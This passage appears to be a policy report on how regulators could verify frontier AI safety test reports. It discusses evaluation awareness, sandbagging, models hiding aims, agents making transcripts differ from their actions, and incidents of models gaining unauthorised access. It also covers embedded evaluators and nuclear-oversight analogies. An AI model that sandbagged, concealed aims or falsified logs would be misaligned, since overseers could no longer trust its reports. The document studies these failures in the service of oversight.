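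If the regulator holds a copy of the model, a method that takes less computation may be enough. In *TOPLOC*, the provider sends a compact fingerprint of the model's internal activity with each answer, and the checker re-runs the request and compares the result with the fingerprint. In the paper's tests, this method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms.

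### A model that changes after its test

Suppose Tarn, the imaginary developer, lodges the hash of its model on the day testing ends, after the model has failed in all forty attempts to attack a simulated network. Two weeks later, Tarn's engineers fine-tune the model on records of office work so that it stops early less often on long tasks, and they release the result without telling the regulator.

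| Check | What the regulator would find | What it still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the file in use | A mismatch, if Tarn hashes the file it really serves | How much the model's behaviour changed |
| Comparison of answers | Probably a difference, though it could miss a narrow one | Whether new weights or new instructions caused it |
| Secure hardware | A signed hash that is not on the register | What Tarn runs on its other machines |
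| Proof of computation | No valid proof for the registered weights | Whether Tarn changed the model or the proof failed for technical reasons |

All four could show that Tarn's report no longer describes its product, but none could show whether the product is more dangerous. To find that out, somebody has to repeat the attack. Suppose the new model gets into the network in six of forty attempts, or 15 per cent, which is above Tarn's danger threshold of one in ten. If fine-tuning had made no difference, there would be only about a 1 per cent chance of all six successes falling in the second batch and none in the first. Training on office work has therefore probably made the model better at hacking, even though Tarn did not intend it to.

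### Which changes should require new tests

Developers change their systems too often to retest after every change, though that would be the safest rule. California's law requires a new public report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model. It doesn't define the term, so Tarn could sincerely decide that two days of fine-tuning was not substantial.

A threshold based on computing power would be clearer, but it would miss some of the worst changes. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues bypassed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. New tools or a higher token limit can also make a model more capable without further training.

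Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit findings should state the conditions under which they hold and lapse automatically when those conditions end. A regulator could apply this to test reports by attaching to each one a list of the hashes and settings it covers. If Tarn changed anything on the list, it would have to register the new version and run a short, fixed set of tests. A full retest would follow if the results rose by more than a set amount, or if Tarn had added tools, raised token limits or weakened a safeguard.

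The short tests should compare each version with the last fully tested one, not the previous one. Otherwise, if a rise of 5 percentage points triggered a full retest, ten updates that each added 3 points could raise the success rate by 30 points without triggering one. The tests also need enough tasks to detect such rises, sometimes hundreds.

Urgent repairs need an exception. When a developer learns of a way around its safeguards, waiting for new tests would give people more time to exploit it. The developer should be able to immediately release a change that only tightens safeguards, provided that it registers the new version the same day and tests it soon afterwards.

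## When a model behaves differently under test

Suppose a regulator has confirmed that Tarn, the imaginary developer, ran its forty attacks on a simulated network, reported every test, and released the same model it tested. The model failed every time. It might still be able to break into a real company, because it might have noticed that the network was simulated and failed on purpose, or Tarn might have trained it to fail there.

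Both problems differ from weak elicitation, which testers can fix by giving the model more tokens or better tools. Neither fix helps if the model is holding back.

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. It doesn't distort the results if the model would have behaved the same way in real use. But a model may behave better because it expects someone to judge it, or worse because it expects no real consequences. It may also do badly on the test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

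Tarn's engineers might train the model to the test, using networks like this one until it reliably refuses or gives up. This would work even if the model had no idea it was being tested. A network that Tarn had never seen would probably expose this training, but it would be less useful against a model that is good at spotting tests, which might recognize the new network as a test too.

### How often models recognise a test

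*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real conversations and coding sessions, then asked each model up to five questions about each record, such as whether the person seemed to genuinely need the answer.

Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.89 means that, given a random test and a random piece of real use, the model rates the test as more test-like about 89 per cent of the time. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones. All three companies have since released stronger models, which may well score higher.

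These scores probably overstate what a model would notice by itself, since the researchers asked it directly. They also depend on the model answering honestly, which Li and colleagues did not test. The models all tended to rate sessions involving Claude as more realistic than those involving other companies' models. A developer could therefore make its model look less aware of tests by choosing which real conversations to compare against the tests, so a regulator should choose them itself.

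A model that can recognise a test doesn't necessarily act on that knowledge. Anthropic tries to measure whether it does by reading the model's internal activity during simulated scenarios. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means the readings connect the model's recognition of the test to a concrete choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that level. The figures for three earlier models were 36 per cent (Opus 5.5), 35 per cent (Mythos 5.1) and 32 per cent (Opus 5).

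The post objects that Anthropic's system card does not estimate how much those choices changed, or in which direction. This is a serious omission, because a model that is slightly more polite in 43 per cent of its tests is much less worrying than one that conceals sabotage in 1 per cent, and a regulator can't tell from the 43 per cent figure which kind of model it is dealing with.

An experiment on an older model shows that the effect can be large. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of Anthropic's alignment tests, which look for actions that a developer would not want. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains that researchers then found a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponded to recognising a test. When they subtracted this pattern while the model ran, the rate of misbehaviour rose to roughly 8 per cent. The true rate could be higher, because the subtraction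 only partly suppressed the recognition, or lower, because interfering with a model's internal activity can disturb the model in other ways. Even so, the original zero is not evidence of good behaviour.

Developers sometimes decide that a test's results are too unreliable to report in full. In its system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic withheld the full results of tests in which the model could commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for a crime. The model had often remarked that the scenarios were tests, so Anthropic did not trust its behaviour in them to represent what it would do in a real emergency. Withholding the results was honest, but it left outsiders without a result.

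Such remarks are the easiest sign of evaluation awareness to collect. Li and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that their rate rose from 20 to 80 per cent while Sonnet 4.5 was in training. Anthropic also found significantly more of them in Claude Sonnet 5 than in its earlier models. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so counting remarks gives only a minimum for how often this happens.

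That minimum may become less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) states that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. An outsider with complete transcripts might therefore learn less about why a model made its choices than they would have a year ago.

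### Finding deliberate underperformance

Models can sandbag if they have a reason to. In tests that Apollo Research published in December 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 99 per cent of arithmetic questions correctly when it had a reason to do well, but only 34 per cent after reading that a high score would lead its developer to remove its arithmetic skills. The situation was contrived, and the result doesn't show how often current models sandbag on real tests for dangerous abilities. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview discusses the possibility. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) judges that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, but lists the chance that they do among the limits of its assessment.

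It is hard to measure how well investigators catch sandbagging in ordinary models, because nobody knows which of them are doing it. Britain's AI Security Institute therefore ran a blind exercise in which some models had been deliberately made to sandbag (Taylor, Black and colleagues, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025).

One team trained five versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Two did badly on certain tests unless a password appeared in the question. The team required each of these to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one test, which proved that it had the ability and was not using it without the password. The other three performed normally, but the team gave them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to make them look suspicious.

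A second team had to work out which of the five models were sandbagging. It first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified one model correctly, flagging all three honest models as sandbaggers and missing one of the two real ones. The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and classified two correctly, which is below the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

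The second phase was more successful than its score suggests. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. The team still struggled to identify them because the same training also improved some of the honest models. That difficulty matters less for a regulator, because an official who wants to know whether Tarn's model can attack a network needs to know its full ability and doesn't have to prove that it was hiding anything.

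The official needs permission to train the model and a correct example to train it on. In the exercise, the examples came from a stronger model, but there is no stronger model to provide examples for the most capable model in the world. A human expert could write one instead, although an example of a complete attack on a hardened network would be long. The examples also have to come from the test in question. Training the models on tests they were not sandbagging did not reliably reveal what they could do on the tests they were sandbagging.

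Five models and one team are too few to give a general detection rate. The exercise may also have been harder or easier than the real problem. The planted models had learned to underperform directly, so they wrote no reasoning that might have exposed them. A model that chose to sandbag through its own reasoning might leave more clues, but it might also resist the training that restored performance here.

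### Looking for a hidden aim

A model's aim can be harder to find than its abilities, because investigators may not know what to look for. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit known errors in the system that graded its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send it questions, failed.

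Seth and Sankarapu cite this result in favour of tools that examine a model's internal activity. The winning teams used such tools, but they could also search the training data, so the comparison can't show how much the tools contributed. This matters to a regulator that could get either the tools or the training data, but not both.

A newer tool gives some evidence that access to a model's internals can be enough to investigate it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how one copy of the model turns a snapshot of internal activity into a written description, and another copy tries to reconstruct the snapshot from the description alone. Researchers train both copies to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible, so the description has to carry information about the original activity.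 AI agents with the tool did better than those without it at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, and could succeed without seeing its training data.

Anthropic used the same tool on Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. The tool's training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than true descriptions, so a description can sound plausible and be wrong. The researchers therefore checked their main findings by other methods, and a regulator should expect a developer to do the same.

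### Training to the test

A developer can produce a misleadingly good result without meaning to. In May 2026 Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported experiments on older Claude models. When they trained a model directly on cases resembling a safety test, it did better on that test but not on separate audits. Training it to advise people on ethical dilemmas, a task quite unlike the test, cut misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Two models can therefore get similar scores even though one has learned to behave well more generally and the other mostly in cases like those in the test.

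A model may behave differently under test just because its training data described tests. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* summarises research in which models trained on descriptions of how evaluations work scored as safer on benchmarks. Such descriptions are common on the internet, where developers collect training data, so a developer could contaminate its own results by accident.

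The usual way to check whether a model has memorized a test is to write a new one of equal difficulty and compare the scores. Researchers at Scale AI did this in 2024 for a well-known set of school arithmetic problems. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, which suggested that they had partly memorized the old ones. The most capable models showed little sign of this.

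A regulator could do the same with Tarn's network. If Tarn's model failed all forty attacks on the network Tarn used but succeeded in half the attacks on a new one of similar difficulty, the most likely explanation would be that Tarn had trained it on the first network. The regulator could then ask for the training records to check whether this was deliberate. The regulator would have to keep the new test secret and replace it once the developer had seen it.

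This check matters more for safeguards than for abilities. When outside testers find harmful requests that a model answers, the developer can make the problem look fixed most quickly by training the model to refuse those exact requests. Retesting with the same requests would then give a perfect result even if the model had not learned to refuse similar ones.

### Why good behaviour can't prove that nothing is hidden

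New tests and more effort still leave the case of a model that conceals something whenever anyone tests it. Seth and Sankarapu build their argument on this case:

1. Laws and official guidance increasingly call for evidence that a model lacks certain dangerous properties, such as hidden objectives or a tendency to escape control.
2. The evidence they accept comes mostly from tests of behaviour and from company documents.
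3. A model that hides such a property during tests leaves the same record as a model that never had it.
4. Tests of behaviour therefore can't establish that the property is absent.
5. Measurements of internal activity might distinguish the two models, but outside evaluators don't routinely get the access they would need, and the methods are immature.

They conclude that governments are treating some safety claims as better supported than they are, and call this "fragile assurance".

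To show how common the problem is, they extended their comparison of required and available access from seven instruments to 21 laws, standards and voluntary frameworks. They rated three red, meaning that the necessary access is not available at scale: the EU AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, California's SB 53 and its vetoed predecessor, SB 1047. They rated sixteen amber, including Article 55, the EU's main testing duty for frontier models. Amber means that evaluators could verify some claims or could do so under special arrangements. Singapore's AI Verify was partly green because most of its claims are about things tests can measure, such as bias and robustness. They did not rate the last one, a UN resolution.

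The coding is a rough guide, because Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 against the original legal texts and wrongly describe SB 53 as having no civil penalties. The first premise also depends on how one reads the laws. SB 53's reporting duties, for example, don't require a developer to prove that its model has no hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu accept that a company could comply fully while the gap remained, so their complaint is about what readers will infer from the reports.

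The third premise is the crux, and it is true only of a model that conceals itself perfectly. A model that sometimes slips would leave a different record, and then a clean result would count for something. How much it counts depends on how often the model would slip. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that Tarn's model has a hidden aim. If p is that chance and c is the probability that testing would expose a model with such an aim, then after a clean result the chance falls to:

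p(1 − c) / (p(1 − c) + 1 − p)

If testing would expose it 80 per cent of the time, a clean result reduces the official's estimate from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent. If the model recognises most tests, so testing would expose it only 8 per cent of the time, the estimate falls to about 9 per cent. Tarn could report the same clean result in both cases. Measurements of evaluation awareness belong in test reports because the official has little basis for choosing c without them.

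### What tests can show, and what internal measurements add

Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are enough to show that a model has an ability, and much of the testing that frontier AI laws call for is testing of abilities. The argument is also weaker for hidden abilities than for hidden aims, because training a model on worked examples may bring out an ability it would otherwise conceal.

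Some people argue that well-designed tests can put a useful upper limit on the probability of hidden problems in AI models, as they do for aircraft and medical devices. Seth and Sankarapu reply that physics and chemistry limit the ways those products can fail, and that engineers know most of those ways. Nobody has a similar list of the ways AI models can fail.

A developer can also draw on evidence other than tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment (aims the company didn't intend) that affects their behaviour broadly. It cites Anthropic's experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to cause problems, the way the current models were trained, and the results of alignment tests. Together, these are stronger evidence than any one of them alone, but they overlap. If earlier models also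 recognised tests, the company's experience with them is weaker evidence than it seems. The report lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than Anthropic believes.

Measurements of a model's internal activity could add evidence that doesn't depend on its outputs. The simplest method is a probe, a small program that learns to recognise a pattern in that activity. Seth and Sankarapu cite a 2025 study in which probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest ones.

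Those rates are impressive in a laboratory but less so in ordinary use, where deception may be rare. If one answer in a thousand is deceptive, a probe that catches 95 per cent of them would raise 950 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones in a million answers, so fewer than one alarm in ten would be correct. Probes also did better than reading transcripts in the British sandbagging exercise, but the double negatives that one team had planted caused false alarms.

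Seth and Sankarapu therefore want regulators to rely on more than a probe. They propose a voluntary trial in which an outsider reproduces three kinds of evidence for a specific claim, such as that a model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons. A probe would have to detect the relevant pattern, disabling the parts of the model that seem responsible would have to weaken its refusals, and a comparison with the model before safety training would have to show that the pattern appeared during that training. They think simpler versions are feasible now for models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, but the full set is not yet practical for the largest models. A developer could also train its model to produce the expected patterns, another form of training to the test.

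The most current assessment of these methods comes from people who build them. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely, which proved difficult, to safety work that can produce benefits within 18 months. The team has had more success translating internal activity into text, and Anthropic now bases some of the monitors it runs on its products on such tools. But the team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A regulator should probably be similarly cautious, investigating further when the tools find something but taking only weak reassurance when they don't.

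They could still be useful soon. The European Commission's testing rules let officials inspect and change a model's internal state, the access researchers needed for the Sonnet 4.5 experiment. Officials could run their own tests while partly suppressing the model's recognition that it is being tested, and ask the developer to explain any large difference in its behavior.

### Measuring models in real use

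Car regulators once faced a similar problem. Some Volkswagen diesel cars passed official emissions tests because the company had programmed them to detect test conditions, such as the pattern of speed and steering, and then turn their pollution controls fully on. Outside the laboratory, the controls were not fully on.

In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University, working for a non-profit called the International Council on Clean Transportation, fitted portable equipment to three diesel cars and measured their exhaust on the road. The two Volkswagens emitted 5 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, although both met the limit in a laboratory. The researchers didn't have to read the software or know why the results differed. Regulators pressed Volkswagen for an explanation for more than a year, and the company admitted cheating in September 2015, after they threatened not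 to approve its models for the next year. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software used to cheat. The EU later added road tests to its approval process.

The equivalent for AI is to compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use. One way is to take real conversations, remove personal information, and have a new model continue them. These requests should be harder for the model to distinguish from ordinary work. *AI safety at the frontier* summarises research in which this method measured misbehaviour more accurately than conventional tests. The method can be used before release, so nobody outside the company is exposed to the model while the regulator waits for an answer.

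Real events can also change how seriously a company takes its own test results. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. They happened during security tests with the usual safeguards off, after a mistake in an outside company's set-up left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic attributes the incidents partly to motivated reasoning and to a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had described both tendencies in earlier system cards, but in its September system card it raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

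Monitoring after release covers far more situations than any test, and it may catch behaviour that a model hides when it recognises a test. It works less well than road tests do for cars, because a dirty engine pollutes on every trip, while a hidden aim might affect one conversation in a million. A monitor would have to check about three million conversations for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one such case, and would then have to recognise it. Developers also can't monitor copies of a model that people have downloaded and run on their own machines. And if the harm is a biological attack, monitoring may not reveal the behaviour until the attack that the law was meant to prevent has happened.

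## Placing inspectors inside the company, and the lesson of nuclear oversight

Monitoring a released model reveals nothing about the models a developer keeps for its own staff. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, involved an unreleased OpenAI model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model's final version could not have caught such incidents, because they arise much earlier in development. Apollo would gain if governments agreed, since it is preparing to work as an embedded evaluator, but it is right about when these incidents arise.

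Embedded assessors, who work inside the company, can start that early. Nuclear regulators have placed inspectors on site for decades, and their failures are well documented.

### What someone inside can check

An assessor inside Tarn, the imaginary developer, would have several chances to notice the second network that Tarn left out of its report. The assessor could read the job logs, talk to the engineer who built the network, ask about a meeting in somebody's calendar, and keep asking questions if the answers didn't match the report.

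The assessor could also check whether Tarn's decisions followed from its results. Outsiders see a release date and a statement that the model was below the danger threshold. Someone inside can find out when each result arrived, whether anybody changed the threshold or the scoring afterwards, and whether the person who approved the release had seen the worse figure.

Some evidence exists only while a model is in training. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* cites a study of OpenAI's o3 in which the rate at which the model remarked on being tested rose from 2 per cent to over 20 per cent during one stage of training. The paper warns that signs of scheming can also grow during training and then disappear from view before the model is released. An assessor who can test checkpoints saved during training might see the rise and ask what happened next.

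Staff may tell an assessor things that nobody wrote down, including worries they haven't raised with their managers, but they may also become guarded or move conversations to a channel the assessor can't read.

### The first two assessments

The non-profit METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems in March 2026. A few months later it worked with Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, on the Hugging Face breach.

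| | METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July and August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To attack part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents | To investigate how OpenAI's agents behaved during the breach |
| People | One | A small team |
| Time on site | Three weeks | Six days, after planning for two |
| Access | Live monitoring systems | About 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, with answers from staff |
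| Limits | Covered only some of the monitoring systems | No chance to query the model involved, and no direct access to infrastructure data |

METR found several weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring that the company had not known about, and Anthropic fixed one of them within a day. This is good evidence that an outsider with deep access can find faults, but weaker evidence about verification, because METR was looking for weaknesses in a system and not checking whether a test report was true. METR's public account also left out some context and did not mark every omission.

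The OpenAI investigation was closer to an audit of records, and it shows how hard such an audit can be. Reading the message-board entries alone, at ten seconds each, would take one person more than 3,300 hours. The investigators handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable, and used about $400,000 of computing credits. According to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), OpenAI provided the credits free, and the model that did the analysis came from the same family as one involved in the attack. If models in that family tend to miss the same things, the analysis could have missed them too.

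METR and Redwood estimated that about 10 per cent of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts because test environments had reset or stopped early. In roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they reviewed, the agents had used tricks that made the recorded commands and outputs differ from what the agents had done. A log can therefore be inaccurate even if nobody at the company has falsified it, and an inspector who compares a report with the transcripts may also need to check the transcripts against another record.

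Both companies agreed to host their assessors. Neither exercise shows whether an embedded team would catch a developer that was trying to deceive it.

### What the chief executives promised

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to host embedded evaluators with ongoing access. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised employee-like access too, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft said they generally supported the idea.

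Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the next month, showed how much that can matter. It examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could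 and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what was withheld, but they still have to take METR's word for the conclusions. A regulator with a legal right to the unredacted version could check them against the evidence.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo, on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised two months earlier. OpenAI presents the arrangement as fulfilling a different pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies agreed to work with outside auditors or evaluators, and it may well do so. Mowshowitz hopes this first phase will lead to the fuller access Altman promised. It might, but no law requires it to.

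### Seven choices

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* discusses seven choices that a company and its assessors must make. In most of them, the options that make an assessment more convincing also make a company less willing to host it.

The first is what to examine. The paper recommends starting with how the company monitors its internal AI agents, how it restricts them, and whether its models pursue the aims their developer intended. METR's pilot has shown that examining the monitoring is practical, though findings go out of date as the systems change. Restrictions are a useful backstop if monitoring fails, but studying them exposes sensitive security details and, as far as the paper's researchers know, nobody has tried it. Studying the models' aims could reveal problems before release, but it requires access to secret training methods and assessors as skilled as the company's senior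 researchers. The paper leaves the protection of model weights for later. A government that wants to verify test reports would also have to include the company's own test records. Otherwise, the assessors could do excellent work without ever looking for Tarn's second network.

Assessors can gather evidence from systems, staff and documents. Testing a live system shows how a safeguard behaves, but a mock attack may set off false alarms or disrupt other work. Interviews fill in what the documents leave out, although staff can be forgetful or cautious. Documents let assessors check the company's claims, but they take lawyers' time to prepare, and a court might later order the assessors to hand them over. The paper recommends that assessors use all three, and that companies grant requests for further information by default and give a reason for every refusal.

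A visit of fixed length is easy to plan but may end before the work does, as the visit to OpenAI would have if the company had not agreed to extra days. An open-ended visit lets assessors finish, but it makes costs unpredictable and leads to arguments about when to stop. The paper favors a continuous presence because it leaves no gaps between visits and lets assessors see whether fixes last. This takes the most staff, and assessors who share an office with a company for years may start to adopt its views. Having colleagues from outside the company review their findings would help.

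If assessors aren't there continuously, someone has to decide when they visit. Letting the developer decide is simple and suits a pilot, but the developer may invite them only when it expects good results. A regular schedule avoids that, though it gives the developer time to prepare. Visits triggered by an incident or a major change send scarce assessors where they are most useful, provided the developer reports the event. Surprise visits give the best picture of ordinary conditions but are awkward to arrange where visitors need vetting and supervised computers.

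The contract matters as much as the timetable. Clear access rights stop a company from narrowing an assessment that is going badly, but nobody can list in advance everything the assessors will need. Requiring assessors to use company laptops and banning them from taking copies away makes deep access safer, but if these controls go too far, the company ends up holding the assessors' notes. Rotating assessors and making them wait before they take a job with a developer protects their independence but reduces the already small number of qualified people available. A company's promise not to sue assessors over good-faith work gives them one less reason to soften their findings, if both sides can agree on what the promise covers.

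There are four main options for publishing an assessment. Publishing nothing protects secrets, but the public benefits only from whatever the company fixes. A bare statement that an assessment took place is barely better, and people may assume it means the assessors found no problems. A summary gives the conclusions without enough evidence to judge them. A detailed report provides the evidence but takes longer to clear for release and may expose weaknesses to attackers. A company could also negotiate an exit clause that lets it block publication. This might persuade a hesitant company to take part, but it would also let the company hide the worst findings. The paper recommends detailed reports at least every three months, with the assessors keeping editorial control.

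The final choice is who receives a serious finding if the company doesn't fix it. Without any procedure, the outcome depends on goodwill. A named senior employee can act quickly but may want to play the problem down. The board has more authority, if it is independent enough to use it. A government body can investigate and compel the company to act, so companies may decline voluntary assessments that could lead to a referral. The paper therefore recommends escalating findings only as far as the board for now, and to government later. That may be sensible for a voluntary scheme, but it is too weak for verification. If an assessor found Tarn's missing test and Tarn's board did nothing, the regulator would still be relying on an incomplete report.

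### California's plan to make it compulsory

On 18 November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations for new state legislation. Under the plan, the state would set minimum standards, and independent bodies would test models and verify compliance throughout training, development and deployment, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026). Johnson's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that the state could also order a shutdown if a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong.

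In the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of supportive reactions, Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project says the recommendations include mandatory embedded evaluators. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI notes that the recommendations let the legislature decide who selects and pays the verifiers. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to start work on a law in January.

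A bill followed on 7 December. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) summarises AB 1, under which the state would assign embedded evaluators to every developer that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. State assignment would stop a developer from choosing a lenient assessor. Developers would also have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally, not just before releasing it. They would have 24 hours to report a critical safety incident, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The Office of Emergency Services could order them to disclose information about the incident.

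Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, reports that the bill would lower the computing threshold for a frontier model to 10^25 operations, the EU's figure, and that the state's attorney general is a co-sponsor. The bill still has to pass, and Congress could block it. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a draft federal act, not yet formally introduced, that would override state laws on AI model development for three years.

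### Inspectors who work at the reactor

American nuclear power plants have had inspectors on site since the late 1970s. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, stations at least two at each one. These resident inspectors are government employees who normally move on after at most seven years, so that they don't grow too close to the staff. The operator must give them an office and the same immediate access as regular employees. It must also make sure nobody at the plant announces an inspector's arrival unless the inspector asks.

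Resident inspectors watch tests and repairs, walk through the plant and read its records of faults, while specialists visit for subjects such as radiation protection. NRC inspectors spent 411,490 hours on inspection in 2005, or about 77 hours a week at each plant, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. That is roughly the working hours of two people at a site that may employ hundreds, so inspectors see only a sample of the work, and the NRC depends on what the company tells it for the rest.

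The regulation 10 CFR 50.9 therefore requires the information a plant gives the NRC to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". The same standard applies to records the plant must keep, even if the NRC never asks for them. An operator can break the rule without meaning to deceive anyone, although deliberate violations carry heavier penalties. The operator must also tell the NRC within two working days of identifying information with significant implications for public safety.

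Under a similar rule for AI, Tarn's report would break the law if the second network was material. Tarn could not use California's good-faith defence, and it would have had to report the result without waiting for a request like the EU's.

### False statements at Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, was subject to the rule and had resident inspectors, but neither prevented false statements. In August 2001 the NRC asked operators about cracks found at similar reactors, around tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. It wanted the most vulnerable plants to inspect for cracks by the end of the year, which would have meant shutting Davis-Besse down early.

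FirstEnergy, the operator, replied that earlier inspections gave good reason to keep the reactor running. It did not make clear that boric acid deposits, left by leaking cooling water, had kept its staff from seeing parts of the lid. NRC officials had drafted an order to close the plant, but after discussions with the company they let it run until February 2002. In March, workers found that acid had eaten a cavity through more than six inches of steel. At that spot, only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the reactor's high-pressure water.

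The GAO reported in 2004 that NRC inspectors had known of signs of leaks and corrosion but had not recognised their importance or fully passed on the information. The NRC also regarded FirstEnergy as a good performer, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions. In 2006 the company accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC, and agreed to pay $28 million.

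The on-site nuclear inspectors had some of the evidence, while officials elsewhere had the company's letters. An AI regulator could make the same mistake of dividing the evidence if its embedded evaluators studied monitoring systems while a different office read the test reports. It would be safer to show the embedded evaluators every report before accepting it and ask them what it leaves out. They also need enough technical knowledge to recognise when a strange result is important. A company's good record is not a good reason to stop looking for problems, because a company that hides its problems will also have a good record.

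American policy is now moving towards lighter inspection. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress told the NRC to look for ways to make its oversight and inspections more efficient. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to revise its oversight of working reactors to "reduce unnecessary burdens", with final rules due within 18 months. Some of the old inspections may well have found little, but Davis-Besse shows that a plant can seem trouble-free from the regulator's office and still be unsafe.

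### Correct and complete declarations

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, faces a problem closer to Tarn's. Countries declare what nuclear material they have, and inspectors check the declarations. A declaration is correct if the declared material is present in the stated form and quantity, and complete if it omits no material or nuclear activities that the country should have declared. The same distinction applies to a test report, which can be accurate without being complete.

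The agency checks correctness mainly by accounting:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of nuclear material, receives 200 and ships 180, it should have 520. If inspectors find 517, 3 kilograms are unaccounted for. If the combined error in weighing and chemical analysis has a standard deviation of 2 kilograms, a gap of 3 could easily be due to chance. Inspectors also use seals, cameras and random samples. They set the sample size with a formula that an official could also use to decide how many of Tarn's transcripts to read.

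This method can miss undeclared work, as it did in Iraq. During the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, and found the declared material in order. After the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave them much wider powers. With help from defectors and foreign intelligence, they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. When inspectors tried to photograph trucks carrying away some of the equipment, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Part of the secret work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings the earlier inspectors did not visit.

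The IAEA's agreements covered all of a country's nuclear material, but in practice the agency checked only what countries declared. An AI regulator would be doing the same if it read only the transcripts of reported tests.

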